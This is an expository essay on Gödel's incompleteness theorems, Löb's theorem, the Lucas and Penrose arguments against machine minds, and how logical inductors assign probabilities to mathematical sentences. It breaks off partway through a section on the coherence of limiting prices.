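# Logical inductors' beliefs about their own consistency, and what they show about Gödelian arguments against machine minds

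## What do Gödel's theorems say a machine cannot establish about itself?

Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, published in 1931, limit what a formal system of mathematics can prove, including what it can prove about itself. Gödelian arguments use these theorems to conclude that the human mind is not a machine, usually on the grounds that people can recognise their own soundness and no machine can. A logical inductor is a computable process that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences, including sentences about the consistency of its own axioms, and revises those probabilities as it computes. Whether it is a counterexample to the claim that no machine can recognise its own soundness depends on exactly what the theorems rule out.

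### Theories, proofs and soundness

A theory, written Γ, is a set of axioms that a computer program could list, together with everything that follows from them. A proof in Γ is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a program can check a proof.

Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard example. A few of its axioms fix how zero, "the next number", addition and multiplication behave. The rest are instances of induction. For every property φ that the language can express, there is an axiom stating that if φ holds of 0, and holds of x + 1 whenever it holds of x, then φ holds of every number. There are infinitely many of these, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* points out, it is routine to check whether a given sentence is one of them.

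A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if all its theorems are true. Every sound theory is consistent, because the two halves of a contradiction cannot both be true, but a consistent theory can still prove falsehoods. Consistency is a minimal requirement, since in classical logic an inconsistent theory proves every sentence.

Gödel's method assigns a code number to every formula and every proof, so that statements about proofs become statements about numbers. A program can then check whether y codes a proof in Γ of the sentence with code x, and the language of PA can express this relation. Prov(A) stands for "some number codes a proof of A in Γ", and Con(Γ) for "no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in Γ". Con(Γ) is therefore a claim that every number passes a test a computer can run. If the claim is false, a long enough search will find a proof of 0 = 1, but if it is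 true, no finite search can confirm it.

### The two theorems

According to the first incompleteness theorem, every consistent theory Γ that contains a modest amount of arithmetic has undecidable sentences, meaning sentences that Γ can neither prove nor refute. Gödel constructed a sentence G for which Γ proves

G ↔ ¬Prov(G).

So G amounts to the claim that G has no proof in Γ. If Γ proved G, some number would code the proof, and Γ would prove this by calculation, so Γ would prove Prov(G). But Γ would also prove ¬Prov(G), which follows from G. A consistent Γ therefore does not prove G, and since G amounts to that claim, G is true.

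To rule out a proof of ¬G, Gödel made the stronger assumption that Γ is ω-consistent, meaning that it never proves that some number has a property while also refuting that property for 0, 1, 2 and so on. *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (Feferman 1995) explains that J. Barkley Rosser later constructed a different sentence, which is undecidable as long as Γ is consistent. These results show that a sentence is unprovable in a particular theory, not that it is unprovable in every theory. If G is added to Γ as an axiom, the larger theory proves G in one line, though it has an undecidable sentence of its own.

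The second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent Γ, with slightly more arithmetic in it, cannot prove Con(Γ). The proof reuses the reasoning about G, since the step from "Γ is consistent" to "Γ does not prove G" is elementary enough to carry out inside Γ. So Γ proves Con(Γ) → ¬Prov(G), and hence Con(Γ) → G. If Γ also proved Con(Γ), it would prove G and therefore be inconsistent.

A proof of Con(Γ) inside Γ would give little reason to believe that Γ is consistent. *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, observes that an inconsistent theory also proves its own consistency, because it proves everything. The theorem restricts only what Γ can derive, and other theories can prove Con(Γ). Koellner (2018) notes in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* that second-order arithmetic, for example, proves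 Con(PA). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that many theories can be shown to be consistent by a conclusive argument of a kind mathematicians would accept.

### Löb's theorem

One might expect a strong theory at least to endorse its own theorems one at a time, by proving every instance of the schema "if provable, then true":

Prov(A) → A.

Martin Löb showed in 1955 that it cannot. His theorem is that if Γ proves Prov(A) → A, then Γ already proves A. The instances Γ can prove are the idle ones. Three lines show why a consistent theory cannot prove "whatever I prove is true":

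1. Suppose Γ proves Prov(A) → A for every sentence A.
2. Then it does so when A is "0 = 1", and by Löb's theorem Γ proves 0 = 1.
3. Γ also proves 0 ≠ 1, so Γ is inconsistent.

The second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem, because "if 0 = 1 is provable in Γ, then 0 = 1" is equivalent to Con(Γ), the statement that Γ is consistent.

Löb's own proof needs three facts about provability. If Γ proves a sentence, Γ also proves that the sentence is provable. Γ proves that if A → B and A are both provable, so is B. And Γ proves that whatever is provable is provably provable. The proof uses a sentence S for which Γ proves S ↔ (Prov(S) → A). Inside Γ, if S is provable, then so is Prov(S) → A. Prov(S) is then also provable, so A is provable. This gives Prov(S) → Prov(A). Together with the assumption Prov(A) → A, it yields Prov(S) → A, which is equivalent to S. So Γ proves S. Γ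 therefore also proves Prov(S), and A follows from S and Prov(S).

The derivation works for any predicate that obeys the same three rules as Prov, even if the predicate doesn't mean provability. This matters when the predicate stands for belief.

### A consistent theory with a false axiom

If PA is consistent, it remains consistent when we add the axiom "PA is inconsistent", written ¬Con(PA). If adding this axiom led to a contradiction, PA alone would prove Con(PA), which is impossible for a consistent PA by the second theorem.

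This is possible because the number said to code a proof of 0 = 1 need not be an ordinary number. The new theory proves that such a code exists, but it also proves, by calculation, that 0 is not the code, nor is 1, nor is 2, and so on through every ordinary number. Some structures satisfy every axiom of PA and also contain elements larger than all the ordinary numbers, called nonstandard numbers. PA cannot exclude them. Suppose we add a new name c to PA, with the axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on. A proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of these axioms, and a large enough ordinary number satisfies any finite set of them, so no contradiction follows. In some of these structures, a nonstandard number fits the definition of "codes a proof of 0 = 1". Nobody could write down the corresponding "proof", because it would have no finite length.

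PA plus ¬Con(PA) is therefore consistent and unsound. Feferman uses it to correct a slip by the physicist Roger Penrose, who had written that a consistent theory stays consistent when one adds its own Gödel sentence. Adding the statement that PA plus ¬Con(PA) is consistent makes this theory inconsistent, because the statement implies that PA is consistent, which contradicts one of the theory's axioms. So adding a true statement can make a consistent theory inconsistent, but only if the theory is unsound.

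### Lucas's argument

In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, the philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961) applies these results to the mind. He argues that a machine has a definite number of types of operation and a definite stock of initial assumptions. If we write these down as rules and axioms, each run of the machine becomes a proof, and the arithmetical statements that the machine can produce as true are the theorems of some theory Γ. If Γ is consistent, the machine cannot produce Γ's Gödel sentence. Lucas argues that people can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the sentence is true, so the machine is not an adequate model of the mind.

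Adding the missing sentence to the machine as an axiom does not help, because the result is a different machine with a different Gödel sentence. Adding a device that keeps supplying Gödel sentences automatically does not help either, because the device follows a rule, so the enlarged system also has a Gödel sentence. Lucas compares the dispute to a game in which the mechanist first names a machine and the opponent replies with something that machine cannot do.

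The problem is the claim that the mind can "see that the sentence is true". Gödel's reasoning establishes only the conditional Con(Γ) → G, which the machine can prove too. To conclude G, the mind must also assert that Γ is consistent. Since the argument starts by supposing that the machine is the mind, the mind has to see its own soundness, or at least its own consistency. Lucas acknowledged that one has to be able to say that the machine is consistent, "and there is no absolute proof of this".

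Lucas returned to the point in a retrospect read at a conference in 1990, *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (Lucas 2003). Hilary Putnam had accused him of sliding from "I can see that if Γ is consistent, then G" to "if Γ is consistent, then I can see that G". Lucas replies that anyone who seriously proposes a machine as a model of the mind must warrant that it is consistent, since an inconsistent machine would assert anything at all. The mind may then take the mechanist's word that the machine is consistent.

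That works in a debate, but the mind has now relied on testimony, and it is hard to see why a machine could not rely on the same testimony. In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, Chalmers (1995) responds to Penrose that there is no contradiction in a system F learning from external sources that it is consistent, and that a contradiction arises only if F reaches this conclusion entirely on its own. The same point applies here.

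Gödel himself drew only a conditional conclusion in a 1951 lecture. In Koellner's restatement, F is the set of theorems of some formal system. If an idealised human mind can prove that F is correct, then it can prove, by some means, something that is not in F. Lucas needs the mind to be able to prove the correctness of whichever F the mechanist names, and this is a strong requirement. Koellner's example is PA plus the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the prime numbers. That theory is consistent exactly if the hypothesis is true, so in 2018 nobody knew whether it was consistent. Settling that one conjecture would not be enough, because Lucas needs minds that can judge every such theory. That would amount to deciding every claim of the form "all numbers pass this test". No machine can do this, so assuming that minds can do it assumes the conclusion.

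Koellner reports two theorems about a formal system for reasoning about proof, truth and K. The system generously assumes that the mind knows every logical validity and knows that it knows whatever it knows. William Reinhardt proved that this system is compatible with the mind's mathematical output being that of some machine. Timothy Carlson proved that it is also compatible with the mind knowing that its output is that of some machine. But the system refutes the claim that there is a particular machine whose output the mind knows to be the same as its own.

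### Penrose's "knowably sound" procedure

Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). The later book works with computations instead of formal systems. Let C_q(n) be the qth computer program running on the number n. Let A be a procedure for detecting computations that never stop. It takes q and n, and if it halts, this signals that C_q(n) runs for ever. A is sound if the signal is never wrong. Running A on (n, n) is a computation that depends only on n, so it is one of the programs on the list, say the kth. When n = k, running A on (k, k) is therefore the same computation as C_k(k). If it halted, A would wrongly signal that C_k(k) never halts. So if A is sound, C_k(k) runs for ever and A never signals it. Anyone who knows that A is sound therefore knows a fact that A does not detect.

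Penrose concludes that mathematicians do not use a "knowably sound" algorithm to establish mathematical truth. In his reply to nine critics of *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose (1996) remarks that none of them disputed this conclusion. His argument needs the algorithm to be sound only about claims that a given computation never halts. Feferman points out that, for a theory containing PA, soundness about such claims is equivalent to consistency.

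There is little reason to dispute Penrose's conclusion that human reasoning is not a knowably sound system, because it could still be a sound system whose soundness we cannot establish. Chalmers finds the conclusion harmless for this reason. If human reasoning is a sound system F, he says, we should expect it to be unable to establish that F is sound. To get further, Penrose has to show that people could see that F is sound if they were shown F. He argues that they could check that each axiom is true and each rule is valid. Chalmers replies that F might be a simulation of a whole brain, which would not divide into recognisable axioms and rules. Logic guarantees that an equivalent set of axioms and rules exists, but the rules could be about as complicated as the original program.

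Penrose grants that it is logically possible for human mathematics to come from a sound algorithm whose soundness people cannot perceive. He finds this far-fetched because the algorithm would have to handle mathematics beyond the reach of standard set theory, and nothing in the lives of remote human ancestors selected for that. This may be a reasonable argument about evolution, but it does not follow from Gödel's theorem. Penrose's second argument starts from the supposition "I am F" and does not require anyone to inspect F.

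### Three readings of "recognise"

Lucas and Penrose both need the mind to recognise its own soundness, and there are at least three things this could mean.

Establishing one's own consistency could mean proving it, and Gödel's second theorem applies directly to this reading. If the statements a mind can prove are the theorems of a consistent theory Γ, the mind cannot prove Con(Γ), the statement that Γ is consistent. It also cannot prove that Γ is sound, since Γ's consistency would follow. Lucas does not claim to have a formal proof of his own consistency.

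For a machine, establishing its own consistency could mean being certain of it. Gödel's 1951 lecture is about someone who perceives axioms to be correct "with mathematical certitude", and Penrose writes about what mathematicians perceive unassailably. The second theorem is about provability. It would also apply to certainty if certainty obeyed the three rules behind Löb's theorem, or if a machine could be certain only of what it can prove, but each of these assumptions needs an argument.

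Or it could mean being confident of it with good reason, which is closest to what Lucas ends up claiming for people. Lucas concedes in 1961 that we can't be completely certain that arithmetic is consistent. He still thinks it "both proper and reasonable for a mind to assert its own consistency", on the informal grounds that people are selective about what they assert and withdraw contradictions when they find them. In the retrospect he adds that knowing something requires adequate backing, not infallibility. Hutton disagreed in 1976. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* summarises him, the probability that we are inconsistent is above zero, so to declare ourselves consistent is to claim infallibility. This objection applies to flatly asserting one's own consistency, but not to merely giving it a high probability.

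Lucas therefore holds the mind and the machine to different standards, crediting the mind with a reasonable assertion but faulting the machine for lacking a formal proof. He justifies this with the premise that whatever a machine produces as true is a theorem of its system. He considers a machine, suggested by the logician Hartley Rogers, that provisionally adopts unproved sentences as axioms and drops them if they lead to contradiction. Lucas answers that the rules for adopting sentences are still rules, so Gödel's construction applies to the enlarged system. Here he assumes that the machine either adopts a sentence or does not.

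The statistician I. J. Good objected that Lucas must prove, not just believe, that he can always outdo the machine. In the passage Lucas quotes, Good says belief would not be enough because it amounts to judging probabilities, which he took to be more than a Turing machine was meant to do. But a logical inductor is a Turing machine whose entire output consists of probability judgements.

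## What is a logical inductor, and how does it form beliefs?

A machine that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences faces a difficulty that I. J. Good pointed out in 1950. The laws of probability require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. An arithmetic calculation proves this, so 1 + 1 = 2 implies it. A reasoner who obeys the laws of probability must then be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even if nobody has computed it, and must be just as sure of every other theorem, however long its proof.

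*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes this logical uncertainty from empirical uncertainty. You can know a computer's program and still be unsure what it will output. Its input may depend on a coin toss you didn't see, and thinking won't tell you how the coin landed. Or the program may compute whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, which you could work out by thinking but haven't. Bayes' theorem describes how to learn about the coin, but ordinary probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about the digit.

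The standard defence of the laws of probability doesn't help, because it applies to anyone who is ignorant of even one theorem. It says that anyone who breaks the laws is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair to that person but together guarantee a loss. If you give the digit a 10% chance of being a 7, you should be willing to sell a 10-cent ticket that pays $1 if it is. A bookie who has computed the digit and found a 7 is certain to make 90 cents.

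Good suggested weakening the laws for limited reasoners. Ian Hacking proposed in 1967 that an implication should constrain a reasoner's probabilities only once the reasoner has proved it, but this leaves open what the probabilities should be before then. Haim Gaifman had worked out in 1964 what it means for probabilities over all the sentences of a language to be coherent, or to fit together as the laws require. Marcus Hutter and colleagues described an attractive coherent assignment in 2013, but Sawin and Demski showed in the same year that no computable process even approximates it. Among other things, Hutter and colleagues wanted confidence in "all numbers pass this test" to approach certainty as the reasoner checks more numbers. No computable reasoner can do this for every such claim and also have coherent probabilities in the limit. This matters here because Con(Γ), the statement that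 Γ is consistent, is a claim of this form.

It is difficult to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical sentences before finding proofs of them. A machine could easily get the theorems right eventually by giving every sentence probability 0, searching through all possible proofs, and switching a sentence to 1 when it finds a proof. But every sentence it hadn't yet proved would stay at 0.

### Theorems, prices and plausible worlds

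A logical inductor works in steps called days, and it may compute for longer each day. It gets its theorems from a deductive process, a program that produces a finite set of sentences D_n for each day n and never withdraws one. For PA, D_n could contain every theorem with a proof of at most n characters. Every theorem then eventually appears, though perhaps extremely late. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the deductive process to a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to a shared database.

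On day n the reasoner gives each sentence φ a price P_n(φ), a fraction between 0 and 1. This price is both the reasoner's probability for φ and the price in dollars of a share in φ, which is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. The reasoner has to buy and sell shares at this price. A market is a computable sequence of such price lists, one for each day.

The market is like a spreadsheet with a row for every sentence and a new column of probabilities every day. These probabilities record what the reasoner already believes, as distinct from what it could work out. For example, most people know that "1 + 1 + 1 + 1 is even" is true, but with a few dozen ones they would have to count.

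The value of a share in an undecidable sentence is less obvious, because the deductive process will never output the sentence or its negation. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value shares relative to a world, which assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence. A world is plausible on day n if it makes everything in D_n true and respects the meanings of logical connectives such as "and", "or" and "not". If D_n contains "φ or ψ", for example, worlds in which φ and ψ are both false are not plausible on day n.

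Early on, there are plausible worlds in which the same digit of π is both a 7 and an 8, because ruling this out takes some arithmetic, not just the logical connectives. The advantage of such a weak requirement is that a machine can check it. For any finite list of sentences, a truth table shows which combinations of true and false are still plausible, but no machine can do the same for consistency with all of PA.

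### Traders and the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues judge a market by whether someone could get rich from it with a simple betting strategy. A trader is a program that produces a trading strategy for each day n, in time polynomial in n. The strategy is a formula that uses the prices up to and including day n to determine how many shares to buy or sell in each of finitely many sentences.

A trader can profit without an opinion on whether a sentence is true. For example, a trader might compare the prices of φ and its double negation ¬¬φ, then buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one, trading a number of shares equal to the price difference in dollars. If φ costs 40 cents and ¬¬φ costs 45, it buys 0.05 shares of φ and sells 0.05 shares of ¬¬φ. The two have the same value in every plausible world, so the trader makes a quarter of a cent whether or not φ is true.

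The formulas must be continuous, so that a tiny change in the prices makes only a tiny change in the orders. Without this rule there might be no acceptable prices. Let χ be a sentence that amounts to "the price of χ today is below 50 cents", which we can construct in the same way as Gödel's sentence. Take a trader that buys a share of χ if the price is below 50 cents and sells one otherwise. This trader profits at every price. If the price is below 50 cents, χ is true and the trader has bought a dollar for less than 50 cents. If the price is 50 cents or more, χ is false and the trader has sold a worthless share for at least 50 cents. A continuous trader can't do this, because if it buys at one price and sells at a higher one, there is a price in between at which it does neither.

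A trader's net worth in a given world is its cash plus the value of its shares in that world. The trader exploits the market if its net worth never falls below some fixed floor in any world that is plausible at the time, while its net worth in plausible worlds rises above every ceiling. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents and a trader buys one share a day. If the deductive process produces the theorem on day 20, the trader has risked at most $10. From then on, its shares are worth $1 each in every plausible world, and the trader gains 50 cents a day forever.

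Traders can also profit from sentences that Γ neither proves nor disproves. Suppose Γ proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ, and a trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents each and ten of ψ at 30 cents each, for $5 in total. Once "φ or ψ" appears, at least one of the two sentences is true in every plausible world, so the shares are together worth at least $10, even though Γ never proves which sentence is true. If the prices stayed the same, the trader could repeat this indefinitely.

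A logical inductor over Γ is a market that no efficiently computable (polynomial-time) trader exploits relative to a deductive process for Γ. This condition is the logical induction criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues explain informally that you can't easily make infinite money by betting against such a market without risking arbitrarily large debts.

The criterion allows a trader to make a large finite profit, so a logical inductor can be badly wrong for a long time. A trader also doesn't count as exploiting the market if there is no limit to what it could lose. For example, a trader might buy 10 shares and sell them at a profit, then do the same with 100 shares, then 1,000, and so on. Its winnings can grow without limit, but so can its potential losses.

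As a result, the price of each sentence converges. If the price of φ kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy one share each time it was low and sell it each time it was high. The trader would make at least 20 cents on every round and never own more than one share. A logical inductor rules this out, so the price of φ must converge to a limiting price, P∞(φ).

### The algorithm

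Garrabrant and colleagues prove that there is a computable logical inductor for every deductive process by giving an algorithm that constructs one. The algorithm simulates the traders and sets prices at which they can't make much money. Its three parts are called MarketMaker, Budgeter and TradingFirm.

MarketMaker deals with a single trader. It takes the trader's formula for the day and looks for prices at which the resulting orders can't gain in any world. This is simple when there is only one sentence to price. Suppose the trader buys 0.7 − x shares when the price is x dollars, where a negative number means selling. The trader does nothing at 70 cents, so MarketMaker sets that price.

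With several sentences, the order for one may depend on the prices of the others. Suitable prices still exist because of Brouwer's fixed point theorem: every continuous map from a cube to itself, in any number of dimensions, leaves at least one point where it was. A list of prices for k sentences is a point in a k-dimensional cube. Garrabrant and colleagues use a map that adds to each price the number of shares the trader would buy at the current prices, or subtracts the number it would sell. The map then replaces any result above 1 with 1 and any result below 0 with 0.

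At a fixed point of this map, the trader can't make money on any sentence:

- If it buys shares of a sentence, the map tries to raise the price. The price can stay the same only if it is already $1, and a share bought for $1 can't make a profit.
- If it sells shares of a sentence, the price must be zero, and selling for nothing can't make a profit either.
- If it does neither, nothing happens.

The exact fixed point may involve irrational numbers, so MarketMaker tests lists of fractions one after another until it finds one close enough that the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n in any world. The trader's total gains are then at most ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1 dollar, so it can't exploit the market.

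The criterion covers infinitely many traders, and TradingFirm combines them into one. It goes through every pair of a program and a polynomial, runs the program for as many steps as the polynomial allows, and uses the output if it is a valid strategy. This list includes every efficiently computable trader. Adding their trades together wouldn't work, because one trader's unlimited losses could cancel another's unlimited gains.

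Budgeter prevents this by shrinking a trader's orders so that its total losses never exceed a budget of b dollars in any plausible world. It doesn't change the orders of a trader that would never have lost that much. TradingFirm then includes the kth trader on the list from day k onwards, once for every whole-number budget b, with its trades multiplied by 2^(−k−b). Together, these copies can't lose more than the sum of b × 2^(−k−b) over all k and b, which is $2. The calculation on day n is finite because only n traders have joined and all sufficiently large budgets have the same effect.

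Suppose some efficiently computable trader exploited the market. Its losses would have a limit, so a large enough budget would never restrict its trades. TradingFirm would receive a fixed fraction of its unlimited profits and lose at most $2 on everything else, so TradingFirm would exploit the market too. But MarketMaker sets each day's prices so that TradingFirm cannot exploit the market. So no efficiently computable trader can exploit it, and the algorithm satisfies the criterion.

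The inductor learns through its traders' gains and losses. Budgeter limits what a trader can lose today to its budget plus whatever it has gained so far. A trader that exploits a real pattern accumulates money and can place larger orders, so MarketMaker has to move the prices further to stop it from profiting. Traders with bad strategies run out of money. The algorithm has no other understanding of mathematics. If we number the basic sentences, the deductive process gives it only information such as "#92305 or #19666 is true".

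### Provability induction

Provability induction is the most important result for the rest of the subject. Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … be an efficiently computable sequence of theorems of Γ. Then the price of φ_n on day n converges to 1 as n grows. If Γ instead refutes every sentence, the price converges to 0. "Efficiently computable" means that a program can write down the nth sentence in time polynomial in n, though proving the sentence may take vastly longer.

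Imagine a slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although Γ cannot prove that it always does. Let φ_n be the statement that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n. Each φ_n is easy to write down, and Γ can prove it by working through the computation. Suppose the proof of φ_n appears on day n².

A trader can use this pattern as follows. If it has no unsettled share, it looks at today's sentence and buys one share if the price is 90 cents or less. It then waits for the proof before buying anything else. Here is how its first three purchases might go:

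| Day of purchase | Price | Day of proof | Profit | Lowest net worth while waiting | Net worth after the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60¢ | 100 | 40¢ | −60¢ | 40¢ |
| 120 | 70¢ | 14,400 | 30¢ | −30¢ | 70¢ |
| 15,000 | 80¢ | 225,000,000 | 20¢ | −10¢ | 90¢ |

Each purchase earns at least 10 cents, and the trader never has more than 90 cents at risk. If the price of φ_n on day n were 90 cents or less on infinitely many days, there would always be another share to buy, and the profits would have no limit. This can't happen in a logical inductor, so from some day onwards the price of φ_n on day n stays above 90 cents. The same argument applies to 99 cents, or any price below $1.

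The trader needs two adjustments. Its orders have to change continuously with the price, so it could buy a full share at 90 cents, nothing at 95 cents, and a proportionate fraction in between. It also has to run in polynomial time, and checking whether the deductive process has settled a sentence could take too long. In the full proof, the trader therefore runs each check for only a limited number of steps and treats a sentence as unsettled until a check succeeds. This can delay the profits but doesn't reduce them.

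Nothing in the argument depends on the proof arriving on day n². It could arrive on day 2ⁿ, or much later still. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example based on Gödel's sentence. For any computable function f, there are sentences G(n) for which Γ proves

G(n) ↔ "G(n) has no proof of at most f(n) characters".

If Γ is consistent, it has no proof of G(n) of at most f(n) characters, for the same reason that it has no proof of Gödel's sentence. Only finitely many strings are that short, and Γ can prove that none of them is a proof of G(n). So G(n) is a theorem, but its shortest proof is longer than f(n) characters. A program can write down G(n) just by putting the number n into a fixed formula. By provability induction, the price of G(n) on day n therefore converges to 1, however fast f grows.

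Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematicians Srinivasa Ramanujan and G. H. Hardy. Ramanujan, who produced remarkable formulas, often without proofs, represents the program that generates the sentences. Hardy represents the inductor, which can verify the claims only slowly. After enough of them have turned out to be correct, Hardy starts to believe new ones as soon as he hears them, even when the proofs are far beyond what he can check. The analogy is good but inexact, because the theorem assumes that every claim in the sequence is provable, and Ramanujan sometimes made mistakes.

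The inductor also learns how sentences are related before it can determine whether they are true. In the example of the slow program, exactly one of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" is true for each input. If the three prices added up to $1.10, a trader could sell one share of each and eventually owe exactly $1, making a profit of 10 cents. The sum of the three prices for input n on day n therefore converges to 1, even if the inductor can't tell which of the three sentences is true.

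### What "in a timely manner" means

Results about logical inductors often say that the inductor assigns certain probabilities "in a timely manner". Take an efficiently computable sequence of sentences φ_n and an efficiently computable sequence of probabilities p_n. The inductor assigns p_n to φ_n in a timely manner if, for every margin of error ε > 0, there is a day N such that

|P_n(φ_n) − p_n| < ε for every n > N.

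By provability induction, a logical inductor learns to believe any efficiently computable sequence of theorems in a timely manner, which means that the probability it assigns to the nth theorem on day n approaches 1 as n grows. In the spreadsheet, with the theorems as rows and the days as columns, these probabilities lie on the diagonal.

The choice of one sentence per day is fairly arbitrary. The even-numbered theorems in an efficiently computable sequence form another such sequence, and so do the odd-numbered ones, so applying the result to both gives accurate prices for two new sentences a day. Applying it to φ₁, φ₄, φ₉ and so on gives an accurate price for the n²th sentence by day n. Garrabrant and colleagues also show that, for large n, the price of the nth theorem is close to 1 on day n and on every later day.

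"Timely" overstates the speed, since the definition puts no limit on N. The inductor might need an astronomical number of days before its prices for a particular sequence are any good. After that, it stays ahead of the deductive process, possibly by an ever-growing margin. The definition also doesn't apply to a single sentence on its own. We can use it to draw conclusions about the price of φ₁,₀₀₀ on day 1,000 only if we know that N is smaller than 1,000.

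### Running time, convergence and ruined prices

Nobody could use this algorithm in practice. MarketMaker finds its prices by trying one list of fractions after another, and for each list it has to check all 2ᵏ combinations of truth values for the k sentences involved. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the running time as "abysmal" and give no figure, because the time depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions. The algorithm also can't be directed to a particular question. Someone who wanted its probability for Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, would have to wait while it processed everything else as well.

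Less ambitious versions would run faster. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter presentation, notes that polynomial time is not essential to the definition. The same construction works with traders that run in linear time, for example, although the inductor would miss some patterns and lose some of the properties the 2016 paper proves. The 2016 paper also suggests choosing a narrow subject, using only very fast traders, and finding approximately stable prices with standard numerical methods such as gradient descent. It leaves open whether such a system would reason well.

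The construction also applies outside mathematics. The basic sentences could describe the pixels of a webcam image, and the deductive process could report what the camera records. Some sentences could be about the camera and others about arithmetic, so one inductor could learn about both.

A faster algorithm would still not come with a useful guarantee about how quickly its prices converge. Suppose there were a computable function f such that, whenever φ is a theorem of Γ, its price stays above 1 − ε after day f(φ, ε). We could then find out whether any given sentence φ is a theorem by running two searches at once:

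1. Look for a proof of φ in Γ.
2. Look for a whole number b and a day n later than f(φ, 1/b) on which the price of φ is 1 − 1/b or less.

If φ is a theorem, the search for a proof succeeds and the search for a low price cannot. If φ is not a theorem, it has no proof, but Garrabrant and colleagues prove separately that its limiting price is below 1, so the search for a low price succeeds. Running both searches would therefore determine whether φ is a theorem. No program can do this for every sentence in a theory like PA, so no such f exists for any logical inductor over such a theory.

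The criterion also permits arbitrary mistakes on any finite number of days. For example, if we change all of a logical inductor's prices on day 23 to zero, the result is still a logical inductor. If a trader could exploit the altered market, a second trader could make the same trades in the original market by storing the altered prices and using them wherever the first trader's formulas refer to day 23. The two traders would make the same gains on every day after day 23, so their net worths would never differ by more than a fixed amount. The second trader would therefore exploit the original market, which is impossible because that market is a logical inductor.

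A market that gives "1 + 1 = 2" a price of zero for the first billion days can still be a logical inductor, as long as it behaves properly afterwards. The criterion by itself therefore implies nothing about what an inductor believes on any particular day, including about its own consistency.

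## How does a logical inductor treat sentences that its axioms cannot settle?

Garrabrant and colleagues summarise their results by calling logical inductors well calibrated, which suggests that about 70% of the sentences priced at 70 cents are true. The theorems behind this summary cover only decidable sentences, which Γ either proves or refutes. The criterion implies something weaker about undecidable sentences.

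### Calibration for decidable sentences

Take an efficiently computable sequence of decidable sentences, and look only at the days n on which the price of φ_n is between 79 and 81 cents. Suppose there are infinitely many such days, and keep a running count of the proportion of these sentences that Γ proves. According to the theorem on recurring calibration, if this proportion converges, its limit is between 79% and 81%. If it never converges, it still keeps coming back arbitrarily close to some value in that range. (The formal version gives partial weight to prices near the edges of the range, because traders' formulas have to be continuous.)

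A forecaster can easily be well calibrated and still make poor forecasts. Suppose it knows that every even-numbered sentence is true and that 60% of the odd-numbered ones are. If it assigns every sentence a probability of 80%, it is perfectly calibrated, but its probability for the even-numbered sentences is too low.

The theorem on recurring unbiasedness rules this out. It lets a critic give each sentence a weight w_i between 0 and 1, using any efficient rule that varies continuously with the prices so far, as long as the weights add up to infinity. The critic then calculates the average error

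Σ w_i (P_i(φ_i) − t_i) / Σ w_i,

where t_i is 1 if Γ proves φ_i and 0 if Γ refutes it. For a logical inductor, this average comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often, and if it converges, it converges to 0. A critic who counted only the even-numbered sentences would find that the forecaster's prices were always 20 cents too low, so no logical inductor could keep pricing the sentences that way.

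Even so, a logical inductor can look very badly calibrated for long stretches. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a sequence of sentences in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Every sentence in the kth cluster claims that the digit of π at position Ack(k, k) is even, so the sentences in a cluster are either all true or all false. The Ackermann function, Ack, grows so fast that the inductor has to set its prices long before anyone could compute the digit. If no efficient method predicts these digits, the prices approach 50 cents, which seems right.

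But the tenth cluster contains a billion sentences, and the nine before it contain about 111 million in total. If the tenth cluster is true, at least 90% of all the sentences through the end of that cluster are true, although the inductor priced most of them at about 50 cents. If the eleventh cluster is then false, the proportion of true sentences falls below 10%, crossing 50% on the way down. The theorem requires only these occasional crossings.

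The average error does converge to 0 if the critic counts only sentences that are far enough apart for an efficient program to work out whether each one is true before the inductor prices the next. In the clusters example, the critic could count at most one sentence per cluster and would have to skip a huge number of clusters after each sentence it counted.

Undecidable sentences never provide this feedback. The calibration theorems also count a sentence as true only if Γ proves it, so an undecidable φ and its negation would both count as false. But the prices of φ and ¬φ approach a total of $1, so they can't both be close to zero. The theorems would therefore be false if we extended them to undecidable sentences.

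### Prices as weights on completions

The prices of undecidable sentences converge because the trader in the convergence argument profits by reselling shares, whether or not those shares ever pay out.

The limiting prices are also coherent, because they satisfy three conditions:

- If Γ proves φ, then P∞(φ) = 1.
- If Γ refutes φ, then P∞(φ) = 0.
- If Γ proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then P∞(φ or ψ) = P∞(φ) + P∞(ψ).

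If the limiting prices broke the third condition, a trader could profit by buying the cheaper side every day and selling the more expensive one, even if Γ never settled either sentence.

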